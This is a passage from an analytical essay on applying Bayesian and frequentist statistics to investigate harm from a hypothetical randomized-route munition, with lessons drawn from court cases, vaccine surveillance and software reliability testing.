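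### Bayes' rule and the prosecutor's fallacy

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For two explanations, H1 and H2, and evidence E, the rule is:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

P(E | H1) is the probability of the evidence if H1 is true, and P(H1 | E) is the probability of H1 once the evidence is known. The last fraction, the prior odds, compares the probabilities of the two explanations before the evidence is known. The fraction before it, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Multiplying these two fractions gives the posterior odds.

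The *prosecutor's fallacy* confuses P(E | H) with P(H | E). A working munition has a 5 percent chance of taking route 5, but that does not mean a munition that took route 5 has only a 5 percent chance of having worked.

Mackor and Prakken's *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio’s of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events* discusses a British murder trial in which this mistake probably mattered. Sally Clark's two baby sons died suddenly, in 1996 and 1998. A pediatrician put the chance of two unexplained natural deaths in such a family at 1 in 73 million by squaring the chance of one, 1 in 8,500. He had no good reason to treat the deaths as independent, and a better figure might be 1 in 850,000. Either number makes a natural explanation look almost impossible, but it is also very rare for a mother to kill two of her babies. If the chance of that is 1 in 1.7 million, then natural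 deaths, at 1 in 850,000, are twice as probable as murder, and the probability of guilt is one third. Mackor and Prakken chose these numbers to illustrate the fallacy, not to estimate what happened. An appeal court quashed Clark's conviction in 2003.

The explanations for a rare event are usually all rare too, so Mackor and Prakken recommend comparing how rare each one is. The same comparison works for the munition.

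### The route 5 calculation

The approved probability of 0.05 comes from the invented example, and the other inputs below are also invented. Before looking at the route, investigators give a faithful draw a starting weight of 0.90, and malfunction and deception 0.05 each. They estimate that a malfunction would put the munition on route 5 half the time, perhaps because many faults reset it to the last route on its list. They estimate that deception would do so 30 percent of the time.

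In 9,000 of 10,000 hypothetical flights, the random process works and nobody interferes, and 5 percent of those, or 450, take route 5. Another 500 have a malfunction, which puts 250 of them on route 5. The last 500 involve deception, which puts 150 of them on route 5. Of the 850 flights on route 5, 450, or about 53 percent, are faithful draws.

| Explanation | Starting weight | Chance of flying route 5 | Weight × chance | Probability after the flight |
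|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful draw | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.53 |
| Malfunction | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.29 |
| Deception | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.18 |

The flight is 10 times as likely under a malfunction as under a faithful draw, and 6 times as likely under deception. It therefore lowers the probability of a faithful draw from 0.90 to 0.53. A faithful draw is still the most probable explanation because it was much more common to begin with.

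Now suppose investigators recover the seed, and a program written from the approved specification recomputes the draw as route 5. If the draw was faithful, this result should nearly always occur, and a probability of 0.99 allows for a damaged log. If a fault or a false signal sent the munition to route 5 regardless of the draw, the recomputed draw would be route 5 only by coincidence, with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99/0.05, or about 20, in favor of a faithful draw over either alternative.

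Investigators who distrust the weapon might instead start with 0.70 for a faithful draw and 0.15 for each of the others. The results for both sets of starting weights are as follows:

| Starting weights (faithful draw, malfunction, deception) | Evidence | Faithful draw | Malfunction | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | Route only | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | Route and seed record | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
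| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | Route only | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | Route and seed record | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The two groups of investigators agree on the leading explanation only when they have the record. The record matters more than their starting opinions in this example because it multiplies the odds of a faithful draw against a malfunction by 20, whereas the change in starting weights divides them by a little less than four.

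The investigators' starting opinions still matter, because the record only slightly outweighs the evidence of the unusual route. Together, the route and the record are only about twice as probable under a faithful draw as under a malfunction. Investigators who started by giving all three explanations equal weight would put the probability of a faithful draw at only 0.55 after considering both.

A likelihood ratio can also mislead because of how investigators define an explanation. Suppose they replace "a malfunction" with "a malfunction that sends the munition to route 5." The flight is certain under this explanation, so its likelihood ratio against a faithful draw doubles from 10 to 20. But only half of all malfunctions fit the new description, so its starting weight falls from 0.05 to 0.025 and the final result is the same. Anyone who sees only the ratio will think the case for a malfunction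 has become stronger.

Mackor and Prakken found this problem in a Dutch fraud case against a couple who had 56 car collisions in 74 months. A forensic expert reported a likelihood ratio of more than a million in favor of a systematic cause over coincidence. The expert's report did not mention that the systematic-cause hypothesis assumed 56 intentional collisions, which made it much less probable before considering the evidence. The couple may well have been guilty, since witnesses described the same method in every collision, but the ratio alone did not establish their guilt.

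### Reporting the result

Forensic experts usually report the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the court. The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026), asks experts to state that their ratio does not show which account is more likely to be true. Which account is more likely depends on all the evidence, including some the expert never sees.

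The guidance also bases the precision of the ratio on the quality of the data. With a large and relevant data set, an expert reports two significant figures for a ratio of 10 or more, and one for a smaller ratio. With limited data that another expert can inspect, the expert gives only an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable," with a verbal description. An expert who relies on experience alone gives a verbal description without a number, and nobody should convert that description back into a ratio. An expert who combines several kinds of data follows the reporting rule for the least precise kind.

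By these rules, engineers would need good data on how often faults leave a matching log to support the seed record's ratio of 20. If they have only their experience to go on, they should say the record is "more probable" under a faithful draw, the wording the guidance suggests for ratios between 10 and 100. They should also disclose that the probabilities are subjective.

In an accident inquiry, unlike a criminal trial, the investigators often have to reach a conclusion themselves, so they need a starting weight for each explanation. They can base these weights on maintenance records for the weapon type and reports of jamming in the area. If they use the jamming reports to set the starting weight for deception, they should not count the same reports again as evidence.

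ATSB's *Investigation report terminology*, a glossary from Australia's transport safety investigators, offers another way to express the conclusion. The investigators can rarely calculate a probability from their evidence, so they use fixed phrases with approximate meanings. A probability of 0.53 would be "about as likely as not," and 0.96 would be "extremely likely," a phrase for 95 percent or more. The more suspicious starting weights give 0.85, which would be only "likely." Reporting the phrase alone hides this dependence on the starting weights, so an inquiry should publish them too.

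### Likelihoods nobody has measured

The least certain numbers in the example are the probabilities that a malfunction or deception would lead to route 5. "Malfunction" covers many different faults. If half of them are resets that always lead to route 5 and the others never do, the overall probability is 0.5. If only a fifth are resets, it is 0.2. So even the likelihood ratio depends on a prior judgment about how common each kind of fault is.

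In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017) criticize experts who present a single likelihood ratio as if it were an objective measurement. Bayes' rule is a method for revising one's own beliefs, and it does not require a juror to adopt an expert's ratio. They want experts to show the range of ratios that reasonable assumptions would produce, starting with a narrow set of assumptions and then widening it.

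The same method works for the munition, using the first set of starting weights and the seed record. If the chance that a malfunction leads to route 5 varies from 0.2 to 1, the probability of a faithful draw is between 0.93 and 0.97. This narrow range assumes that the chance of a malfunction leaving a matching record is only 0.05. With the mistyped cut-off, however, the record matches in half of the flights on route 5. Letting the chance of a matching record also vary, from 0.05 to 0.5, widens the range to between 0.63 and 0.97.

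The mistyped cut-off doubles the chance of taking route 5 to 0.10, so the probability of seeing both the route and a matching record is 0.10 × 0.5, or 0.05. Under a faithful draw, the probability is 0.05 × 0.99, which is practically the same. Investigators therefore cannot use the route and the record to distinguish correct code from code with this error.

*What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* argues that a likelihood ratio has a true but unknown value, and that practitioners should estimate it from samples and report the precision rather than use personal probabilities. For the munition, engineers could introduce 200 faults into test units and count how many cause a unit to select route 5. If 100 did, the estimated probability of selecting route 5 given a fault would be 0.5, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.07 either way.

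Such a test would be much better than a guess, but its margin of error covers only chance variation in the sample. The engineers would choose which faults to introduce, and those may not resemble the faults that occur in combat. Lund and Iyer raise the same concern about the choice of test cases used to estimate forensic error rates. The problem is worse for deception, because an enemy can change methods after the tests.

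### Matching records with a common cause

Suppose the munition kept three copies of its log, and all three match the specification. If each copy were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, the combined ratio would be 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000. But if the computer wrote all three from the same memory, one fault or attacker could have altered them together, so the second and third copies add very little evidence. The Forensic Science Regulator warns experts against this kind of double-counting.

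*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates how much a rare failure affecting all the evidence can weaken a case that seems overwhelming. In one example, witnesses try to pick a criminal out of a police line-up. Each witness is fairly unreliable, but agreement among many should be convincing. The paper assumes a 1 percent chance that the police ran the line-up badly, in which case each witness would pick the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. With even prior odds of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses could then raise the probability of guilt to 95 percent. Beyond a certain point, more agreement lowered the probability, because such perfect agreement was more typical of a biased line-up.

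The munition's logs can also raise the probability of a faithful draw only so far. In the 10,000 imagined flights, malfunction or deception put 400 munitions on route 5. If one in ten of these faults and attacks also rewrote every onboard record to match, 40 flights would have false logs that look perfect, compared with 450 faithful draws. The probability of a faithful draw could then not rise above 450/490, or about 0.92, even if investigators recovered a hundred matching logs from the same computer.

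Only evidence that the same fault or attacker could not have reached can get past this ceiling. Another unit's radar track or a seed fingerprint held by an independent office would qualify. Perfect agreement between records can also be suspicious. Inertial and satellite positions normally drift apart a little, so if the logged positions agree to the meter throughout a long flight, the computer may have copied one from the other.

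When records depend on each other, investigators can draw the connections as a Bayesian network. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) describes this as a diagram in which points represent hypotheses and evidence, and arrows show which depend on which. For the munition, one point would represent whether something altered the memory, with arrows to the seed log and the position log. Investigators can then use the network to calculate a ratio for both logs together. They still have to assume a probability for the alteration, but the network shows that assumption explicitly.

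### An enemy who steers a working weapon

An enemy may be able to make a flight on route 5 more likely without damaging the munition or touching its logs. Suppose the munition checks for air defenses before it chooses a route, and drops any route that looks too dangerous. An enemy places radar decoys along routes 1, 2 and 3, leaving only routes 4 and 5, with approved probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05. If the program keeps the ratio between those two probabilities, the probability of route 5 rises from 0.05 to one third.

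The munition then draws correctly from the options it has left. The seed is authentic, and replaying the draw with the logged list of options gives route 5. A matching record is therefore as probable under this kind of deception as under a faithful draw. If the chance of a match under deception rises from 0.05 to 0.99 with the other numbers unchanged, the probability of a faithful draw falls from 0.96 to 0.73, and that of deception rises from 0.02 to 0.24.

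To detect this, investigators need to know why the munition dropped the three routes. They could find out from its radar data or by searching the ground for decoys. If the enemy had put real guns there, the munition would have sensed the danger correctly, and there would be no deception in the sense used here. The approvers would instead have to explain why they let an enemy's choice of gun positions make the most dangerous route nearly seven times as likely.

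### Explanations nobody listed

The probabilities in the example add up to one because the calculation assumes that a faithful draw, malfunction and deception are the only possibilities. This gives every other explanation a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. One excluded explanation is that a planner loaded a mission file from a training exercise in which route 5 was the only option. In that case, the munition and its code would have worked and no enemy would have interfered, but the draw would not have come from the approved distribution.

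Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces an exchange, first published in 1962, in which George Barnard objected that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data. Leonard Savage replied that one can always add "something else" to the list, though he admitted that the probability of the data under it would be vague. Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads under "something else." No one can say, because that hypothesis does not describe how the penny behaves.

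The vagueness of "something else" can make the seed record inconclusive, even if that explanation gets a starting weight of just 0.02 and the other three share the remaining 0.98 in the same proportions as before. The probability of a faithful draw stays at 0.96 if the unknown cause would never have produced this route and record, but drops to 0.67 if it would always have produced them, as the training file would.

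Barnard preferred likelihood ratios because they compare two stated hypotheses and do not need a complete list of possible explanations. Discovering the training file would not change the ratio of 20 between a faithful draw and a malfunction. Mackor and Prakken are wary of reporting such a ratio when the two hypotheses may not cover every realistic possibility, since a court may read it as the probability of guilt. In the Dutch case, for example, the expert compared a systematic cause with coincidence among extremely accident-prone drivers, and left out coincidence among normal drivers. For a weapon inquiry, it seems better to publish the ratio and state which explanations it compares, because engineers can use it while the search for other causes continues.

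Investigators eventually have to decide whether their list of explanations is complete enough. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, argues that this decision should depend on evidence about the list itself. A thorough and open-minded search is a reason for confidence in the list, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. He imagines a lazy detective investigating a robbery who finds a confession, several witnesses and camera footage, and can safely stop there. A diligent detective with conflicting witnesses and many loose ends may still have good reason to suspect she has missed something.

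Jellema also considers how well the known scenarios explain the facts and how good the evidence is. A munition with a complete flight record, a matching seed and no unexplained damage resembles the lazy detective's case. If the computer is in pieces and none of the three explanations accounts for where the debris landed, investigators should doubt that the list is complete and should not give a percentage.

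### A faithful draw from a flawed specification

A 0.96 probability that the draw was faithful does not support the approvers' assumption that route 5 carried a risk of only 0.002 per flight. The route and the seed record are equally probable whether the true risk is 0.002 or 0.02, so the likelihood ratio between those two values is exactly 1.

Of the 850 imagined flights on route 5, 2 percent cause harm if the specification is flawed: nine faithful draws, five flights with a malfunction and three with deception. If the specification is sound, each of these numbers is ten times smaller. Either way, faithful draws make up 53 percent of the harmful flights, as long as a diverted munition is as dangerous on route 5 as one that chose the route itself.

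The harm is evidence that the specification is flawed, because a flaw makes it ten times as probable. If investigators had given a flawed specification a 10 percent chance beforehand, one harmful flight would raise it to about 53 percent. If they had started at 1 percent, it would rise only to about 9 percent. After one incident, the conclusion therefore still depends heavily on the starting estimate, and the seed record cannot help. Investigators would learn much more by finding out who was living under route 5 on the day of the flight and what the approvers had known about them.

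## Testing whether harm is more frequent than was approved

In the five-route example, one harmful flight raised the probability of a flawed specification from 10 percent to about 53 percent. That calculation left out the harmless flights. If the munition has flown 2,000 missions and caused harm once, the 1,999 harmless missions are also evidence, and they count against a flaw.

### Counting harm across the fleet

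Statisticians commonly use the Poisson distribution to model counts of rare events. It applies if every mission carries the same small chance of wrongful harm, r, and harm on one mission does not make harm on another more or less likely. The expected number of harms in n missions is then μ = n × r, and the probability of exactly k harms is:

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1. At the approved rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of harms in 2,000 missions is 0.2. If the specification is flawed and the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the expected number is 2.

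| Harms in 2,000 missions | Probability at the approved rate | Probability if the specification is flawed | Likelihood ratio for the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.819 | 0.135 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.164 | 0.271 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.271 | 17 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.180 | 165 |

At the approved rate, the probability of at least one harm is 0.18, so a single incident is unremarkable. The probability of at least two is 0.018. This is a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the approved rate is correct. Treating it as the probability that the approved rate is correct would be the prosecutor's fallacy. Investigators who initially thought a flaw had a 10 percent chance would raise that to about 16 percent after one harm and 65 percent after two. Starting from 1 percent, they would reach only about 14 percent after two.

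Enough harmless missions can reverse which rate the evidence supports. If the fleet had flown more than about 2,560 missions with only one harm, its record would favor the approved rate over the flawed one.

Two harms in 2,000 missions also leave the true rate very uncertain. The best estimate is 1 in 1,000, but a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 8,300 to 1 in 280.

A count of harms is therefore a poor way to find smaller errors. The mistyped cut-off doubles the rate to 1 in 5,000, which makes two harms only about three times as probable as at the approved rate. The record of route choices works much better. A correct program should pick route 5 about 100 times in 2,000 missions, and in 95 percent of fleets the total will be between about 80 and 120. The faulty program would pick it about 200 times, so investigators could find the error in the logs before it had harmed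 anyone.

The Poisson calculation can exaggerate the evidence if harms cluster. Suppose the military always launches these munitions in pairs, and either both cause harm or neither does. The rate per mission is still 1 in 10,000, but the probability of at least two harms in 2,000 missions rises from 0.018 to 0.095, because one harmful pair is enough. The likelihood ratio for one harmful pair is about 4 instead of 17. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for such dependence between software tests by using a separate probability that a program fails again immediately after a failure.

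### What testing before approval could have revealed

Suppose the developers had flown 1,000 trials without harming anyone. By the *rule of three*, after n trials without an event, rates above about 3/n are implausible at the 95 percent confidence level, because at a rate of 3/n the chance of seeing no events is about e^(−3), or 5 percent. So 1,000 trials without harm exclude only rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the approved rate of 1 in 10,000. Supporting the approved rate would take about 30,000 trials without harm.

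A munition with the flawed specification would have a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 trials without harm, so the approvers could easily have seen a perfect test record for a weapon ten times as dangerous as they believed. They would have needed about 3,000 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harm, but far fewer if testers had flown only route 5. The trials also have to resemble real missions, because flights over an empty test range cannot show that people live under the real route.

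Butler and Finelli made the classic argument that testing cannot demonstrate extreme reliability in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Systems such as aircraft controls may be required to have a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single failure would take more than a million years on average to appear with one test system, and 114 years with 10,000.

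Extrapolating from earlier repairs did not solve the problem. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a model to this trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

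The munition's target is much less demanding, and 30,000 trials may be feasible in simulation. Butler and Finelli's calculations also include a favorable case that resembles the route selector. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, even the one-in-a-billion requirement takes only 1.3 years to test. The munition selects a route once per mission, so engineers can run the selection program millions of times on a workbench. They cannot speed up real flights over neighborhoods in the same way. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

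Prior knowledge can reduce the number of trials required. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) adds such knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90 percent confidence that a vehicle meets a target. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with this belief gives the least favorable result, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains.

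For the munition, suppose engineers are 90 percent confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and want to be 95 percent confident that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favorable prior assigns 90 percent probability to a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and 10 percent to a rate just above 1 in 1,000. Raising the odds in favor of the lower rate from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1 then takes about 830 clean missions. Without the initial confidence, the rule of three would require 3,000.

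An inquiry should be wary of this saving. If the engineers were 90 percent confident because they believed nobody lived under route 5, their calculation assumes what the investigators need to check.

All these methods also assume that the weapon in service behaves like the weapon in the trials. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that repeated trials under the same conditions are independent draws from a stable process. The study concerns AI agents rather than munitions. These agents help commanders plan and manage operations, and they work in many steps, so a small early difference between two runs can change everything that follows.

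An agent's memory can also make test results out of date without any software update. In one of the study's scenarios, a system keeps a picture of activity at sea that mixes observations with its own inferences, and passes it from one watch officer to the next. The stored picture changes how the system behaves, but the version number stays the same, so nothing prompts anyone to test it again.

A munition with a fixed approved distribution avoids this problem in its choice of route. The probability of each route stays the same across missions, so 2,000 missions are 2,000 draws from the same process. If the munition adjusted its probabilities after each mission, its early flights would be weak evidence about its later ones. For agents, Richard and colleagues suggest repeating a task from the same starting memory to measure normal variation, then monitoring the agent in service for larger changes.

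### Chance causes and assignable causes

In the 1920s, the American engineer Walter Shewhart separated *chance causes*, which produce the ordinary variation in a manufacturing process, from *assignable causes*, which engineers can look for and remove. *Quality Control Charts* starts from the fact that even a careful manufacturer cannot make all units identical. *Quality Control* (1927) defines a controlled product as one whose deviations from the average are no larger than chance can explain, and gives methods for checking this from inspection data.

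A control chart for the munition could show how many times it took route 5 in each batch of 100 missions. The expected number is 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Engineers often set the limit at three standard deviations above the expected number, which here is about 11.5. With a correct program, the count would exceed this limit in about one batch in 230. With the mistyped cut-off, it would exceed the limit in about 30 percent of batches, so the chart would have about a five-in-six chance of revealing the error within 500 missions.

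In these terms, an unusual but faithful draw has a chance cause, while a failed component or a new spoofing campaign is an assignable cause. A flawed specification is harder to detect on a chart because it raises the risk from the first mission onward. Harm would continue at a steady 1 in 1,000, and a chart with limits based on the fleet's own history would show a stable process. Investigators therefore have to compare the fleet's rate of harm with the approved rate.

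Tampering, as quality engineers use the term, means reacting to chance variation as if it had an assignable cause, and it can make a process worse. Suppose commanders permanently remove route 5 after one harmful flight, although its risk was exactly what the approvers had accepted. If the program divides route 5's 5 percent probability proportionally among the other routes, the probability of route 1 rises from 0.40 to 0.42, above the approved ceiling, and the munition becomes easier to intercept. A temporary ban may still be sensible while investigators check whether the true risk matched the accepted one.

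### Raising an alarm as incidents accumulate

A military will check the record after every incident rather than wait for mission 2,000, and each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. If analysts apply an ordinary test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate each time, the overall chance of a false alarm grows well above 5 percent. Sequential tests set a stricter threshold so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at the chosen level. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (Lindon et al., 2024) traces sequential testing back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s.

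The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses such a method to monitor new vaccines through weekly data from health records. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula for Poisson counts. If c harms have occurred by the time the approved rate predicts μ, and c is larger than μ, the test statistic is:

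LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

The log likelihood ratio (LLR) measures how much more likely the observed count is under the best-fitting higher rate than under the approved rate. The monitor raises an alarm when the LLR reaches a critical value, which depends on how long surveillance will last.

Suppose the military plans to monitor the munition for 10,000 missions, during which the approved rate predicts one harm. For an overall false-alarm probability of 5 percent, Kulldorff and Silva's critical value is 2.85. One harm triggers an alarm only if it happens within about the first 216 missions. Two harms trigger an alarm if the second comes by about mission 1,950, and three harms do if the third comes by about mission 5,040. Two harms by mission 2,000 give an LLR of 2.81, just below the critical value, even though a single test planned for that moment would give a p-value of 0.018.

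The test is less sensitive because it must remain valid whenever investigators check the data. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) shows a similar effect when it applies another always-valid method to an old medical trial. Death rates were 7 percent in one group and 1 percent in the other, with 100 patients in each, but the evidence score reached only about 15, below the 40 required at the chosen error level.

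Sequential monitoring would still work well for the flawed specification. If the true rate of harm were ten times the approved rate, the monitor would have a 0.987 probability of raising an alarm within 10,000 missions. The alarm would come after about 2,200 missions on average, by which time the weapon would have caused about two harms.

Kulldorff and Silva also tested a rule that allows no alarm until a minimum number of events has occurred. For vaccines, they consider a minimum of three to six reasonable because it often increases the chance of detection and shortens the average delay. For a tenfold risk over this period, however, a military would have little reason to wait for a third harm, because doing so would raise the chance of detection only from 0.987 to 0.993 and delay the average alarm to about 3,000 missions.

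The monitor is much less likely to detect a doubled risk. Over 10,000 missions, its probability of detecting the mistyped cut-off would be only 0.185. Even over 200,000 missions, the probability would be 0.92. This is another reason to monitor route choices as well as harm.

### Which missions belong in the count

The p-value of 0.018 depends on the *exposure*, the number of missions, hours or encounters in which the harm could have happened. Suppose both harms occurred in one district, where the munition flew 200 missions. If investigators count only those missions, the probability of at least two harms at the approved rate falls to about 1 in 5,000. If they count 20,000 missions across all regions, two harms is the expected number. Picking the district after seeing where the harms occurred can therefore make a sound weapon look defective. Adding thousands of training flights over the sea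 can hide a real defect.

The measure of exposure should depend on the hazard. For people living under route 5, it is the number of flights on that route, which would be about 100 in 2,000 missions. For friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot air-defense system, investigators might count either friendly flights within its range or its own engagements, but the two resulting rates measure different things.

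Starting the count because harm has occurred creates another bias. If the first harm prompts an inquiry, investigators should not also count it as a surprising result. At the approved rate, the chance of at least one more harm in the next 2,000 missions is 0.18. An analyst who also counts the first harm and reports "two harms in 2,000 missions" would wrongly give the probability as 0.018.

The same bias arises when many fleets are observed and only the worst one attracts attention. If 50 fleets each fly 2,000 missions at the approved rate, the chance that at least one of them has two or more harms is about 59 percent. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society, describe this problem in cases where a cluster of deaths casts suspicion on a nurse or doctor. They note that if 1,000 events fall at random over a year,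 the chance that some day has eight or more is 93 percent, although the chance for any particular day is below 1 percent.

Software updates complicate the count further. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same software version. Suppose the fleet flew 1,500 missions without harm, received an update, and then had two harms in 500 missions. The likelihood ratio for the flawed rate is 64 for the new version alone but 17 over all 2,000 missions, so pooling the versions would hide much of the evidence against the update.

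Splitting the record can also mislead if investigators choose the dividing point because the harms came after it. They should divide it at documented changes that could have affected the risk, and decide which changes qualify before they see the incident dates. An update to the route selector would qualify, but a new color for the operator's display probably would not.

The logs must be detailed enough to support such a division. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that show when a vehicle's software failed but not how. A count of a safety monitor's failures, for instance, does not separate braking unnecessarily from missing a real danger. They found that assessors using such data can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. In their example,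 each record includes the software version and the operating conditions, such as daylight, dry weather and speed.

Missing reports can make a flawed weapon look sound. If units report only half of harms, the expected number of reports from 2,000 missions with the flawed specification falls from two to one, and the chance of no reports rises from 14 to 37 percent. Investigators who assume complete reporting will put too much trust in a record with no reported harm.

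Near misses could supply more data. If there are ten near misses for every harm, a sound fleet would have about two near misses in 2,000 missions and a flawed one about 20. But if the flawed fleet's crews reported only one near miss in ten, its record would also show about two. A widely publicized accident can raise the count by making crews report events they would previously have ignored.

Some near misses are also hard to classify. If an operator aborts a flight and nobody is hurt, the abort may still have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with a car that brakes. Researchers handle it by reconstructing what would have happened without the intervention. Because that reconstruction depends on a model, an inquiry should report near misses separately from actual harm.

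### Lessons from suspicious hospital clusters

The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk spent years under a murder conviction that depended partly on a badly designed count. At her first trial, a criminologist multiplied three p-values, one for each hospital where she had worked, and put the chance of so many deaths during her shifts at 1 in 342 million. Multiplying p-values this way makes ordinary results look very unlikely. For example, ten hospitals with a p-value of 0.5 each would give about 1 in 1,000. According to Green and colleagues, the true probability may have been as high as 1 in 25. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010.

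Hospital officials had also searched for suspicious deaths after they began to suspect her. Green and colleagues use an invented example to show how much this can distort the evidence. Deaths on a ward rise from 100 to 200 in the year after a new nurse arrives, for reasons unrelated to the nurse. Unbiased experts would call 10 percent of the deaths suspicious in both years, giving 10 and then 20. Experts who know about the nurse call 5 percent suspicious before the arrival and 15 percent afterward, giving 5 and then 30. The apparent increase grows from twofold to sixfold, and the p-value for the difference in the suspicious share falls from 0.59 to 0.007.

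Weapon investigators face the same danger when they decide which casualties were wrongful harm. Green and colleagues recommend withholding information that specialists do not need. The people classifying each strike could receive the images, witness statements and medical evidence without learning which route the munition took or which software it ran. They should also review strikes by other weapons under the same rules. Some American forensic pathologists oppose blinding because they regard the context of a death as relevant to its cause. Weapon investigators could answer a similar objection by withholding only the route and software version until the classification is complete.

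Investigators also need to compare missions flown under similar conditions. In another of Green and colleagues' invented examples, 10 suspicious deaths occur during a nurse's 15 shifts and six during 30 other shifts, which gives a p-value of 0.017. But the nurse works mainly in the morning, when more patients die regardless of who is on duty. Adjusting for the time of day raises the p-value to 0.378. Similarly, a software version could look dangerous because a military uses it mostly near towns.

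When only a few incidents are available, investigators can use a case-control study, which compares each harmful event with similar events that caused no harm. Doctors at a children's hospital in Liverpool used this method after five patients with cystic fibrosis developed a rare bowel obstruction in 1993. The study matched each of 14 cases from several hospitals with four other patients, and linked the condition to high-strength enzyme capsules. Treatment in Liverpool had appeared to double the risk, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the study adjusted for the drugs.

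Investigators could match each of the munition's harmful missions with four harmless ones from the same week and region, and compare their routes, map versions and navigation records. Green and colleagues advise that a panel independent of both the suspect and the employer guide this kind of work, since hospital managers may prefer to blame one nurse rather than their own staffing decisions. The military that approved the munition and the company that built it have similar reasons to prefer some explanations, so neither should choose the comparison missions alone.

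## Deciding whether the approved behavior was itself defective

Even if the seed record and an independent radar track establish that the munition drew route 5 from the approved distribution as designed, investigators still have to decide whether that distribution should have included route 5. A fleet's record can show whether harm is more frequent than the approvers accepted, but not whether they should have accepted that rate, or whether a slightly different set of routes would have been much safer and almost as hard to predict. A design limitation can be worth correcting even if it stays within its permitted rate, as one in an airliner did.

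Investigators can audit the assumptions behind each route, rerun route 5 under the conditions of the accident, and look for a safer distribution that would still have been unpredictable to the enemy. These checks may give different results. For example, the approvers could have estimated every risk correctly and still have overlooked a better distribution.

### Auditing the assumptions

The approvers relied on five estimates of risk, one for each route. Investigators need to find out where each number came from, how old the evidence was and whether anyone had checked it. The figure of 0.002 for route 5 might have come from a census, from satellite images or from one officer's reading of a map. If it came from images, investigators can check whether they were taken before houses first appeared under the route.

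The audit should give the zeros for routes 1 to 4 the same attention. The munition takes route 1 on 40 percent of missions, so a risk of only 1 in 4,000 on that route would add as much harm as the approvers accepted from the whole weapon. The audit should also cover any rule that changes the probabilities, such as the one that raises route 5 to 8.3 percent when planners close route 1.

A single probability can obscure how little the approvers knew. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* uses a range of probabilities instead. In its example, a regulator wants to test a new delivery drone by flying another drone near it. The regulator's engineers could assume that the new drone may turn around at any moment, but then their own drone would have to stay so far away that it tested very little. They could estimate one probability of turning, but a reliable estimate takes many flights. As a compromise,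 they specify a range, and the test drone's controller must meet its requirements for every value in it.

If the approvers had written "between 0.001 and 0.02" for route 5 instead of 0.002, they would have seen before the first mission that the risk could be as high as 1 in 1,000. But a range only helps if it includes the true value, and approvers who were sure that nobody lived under the route would probably have chosen a narrow one.

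### Rerunning route 5

Only about one mission in 20 takes route 5, so evidence about that route accumulates slowly. Engineers can collect it faster by making the program pick route 5 every time, for example by always giving it the random number 0.97. They could then fly an unarmed drone with the same sensors and software, or simulate the flight, and count the runs in which the munition would have hurt someone.

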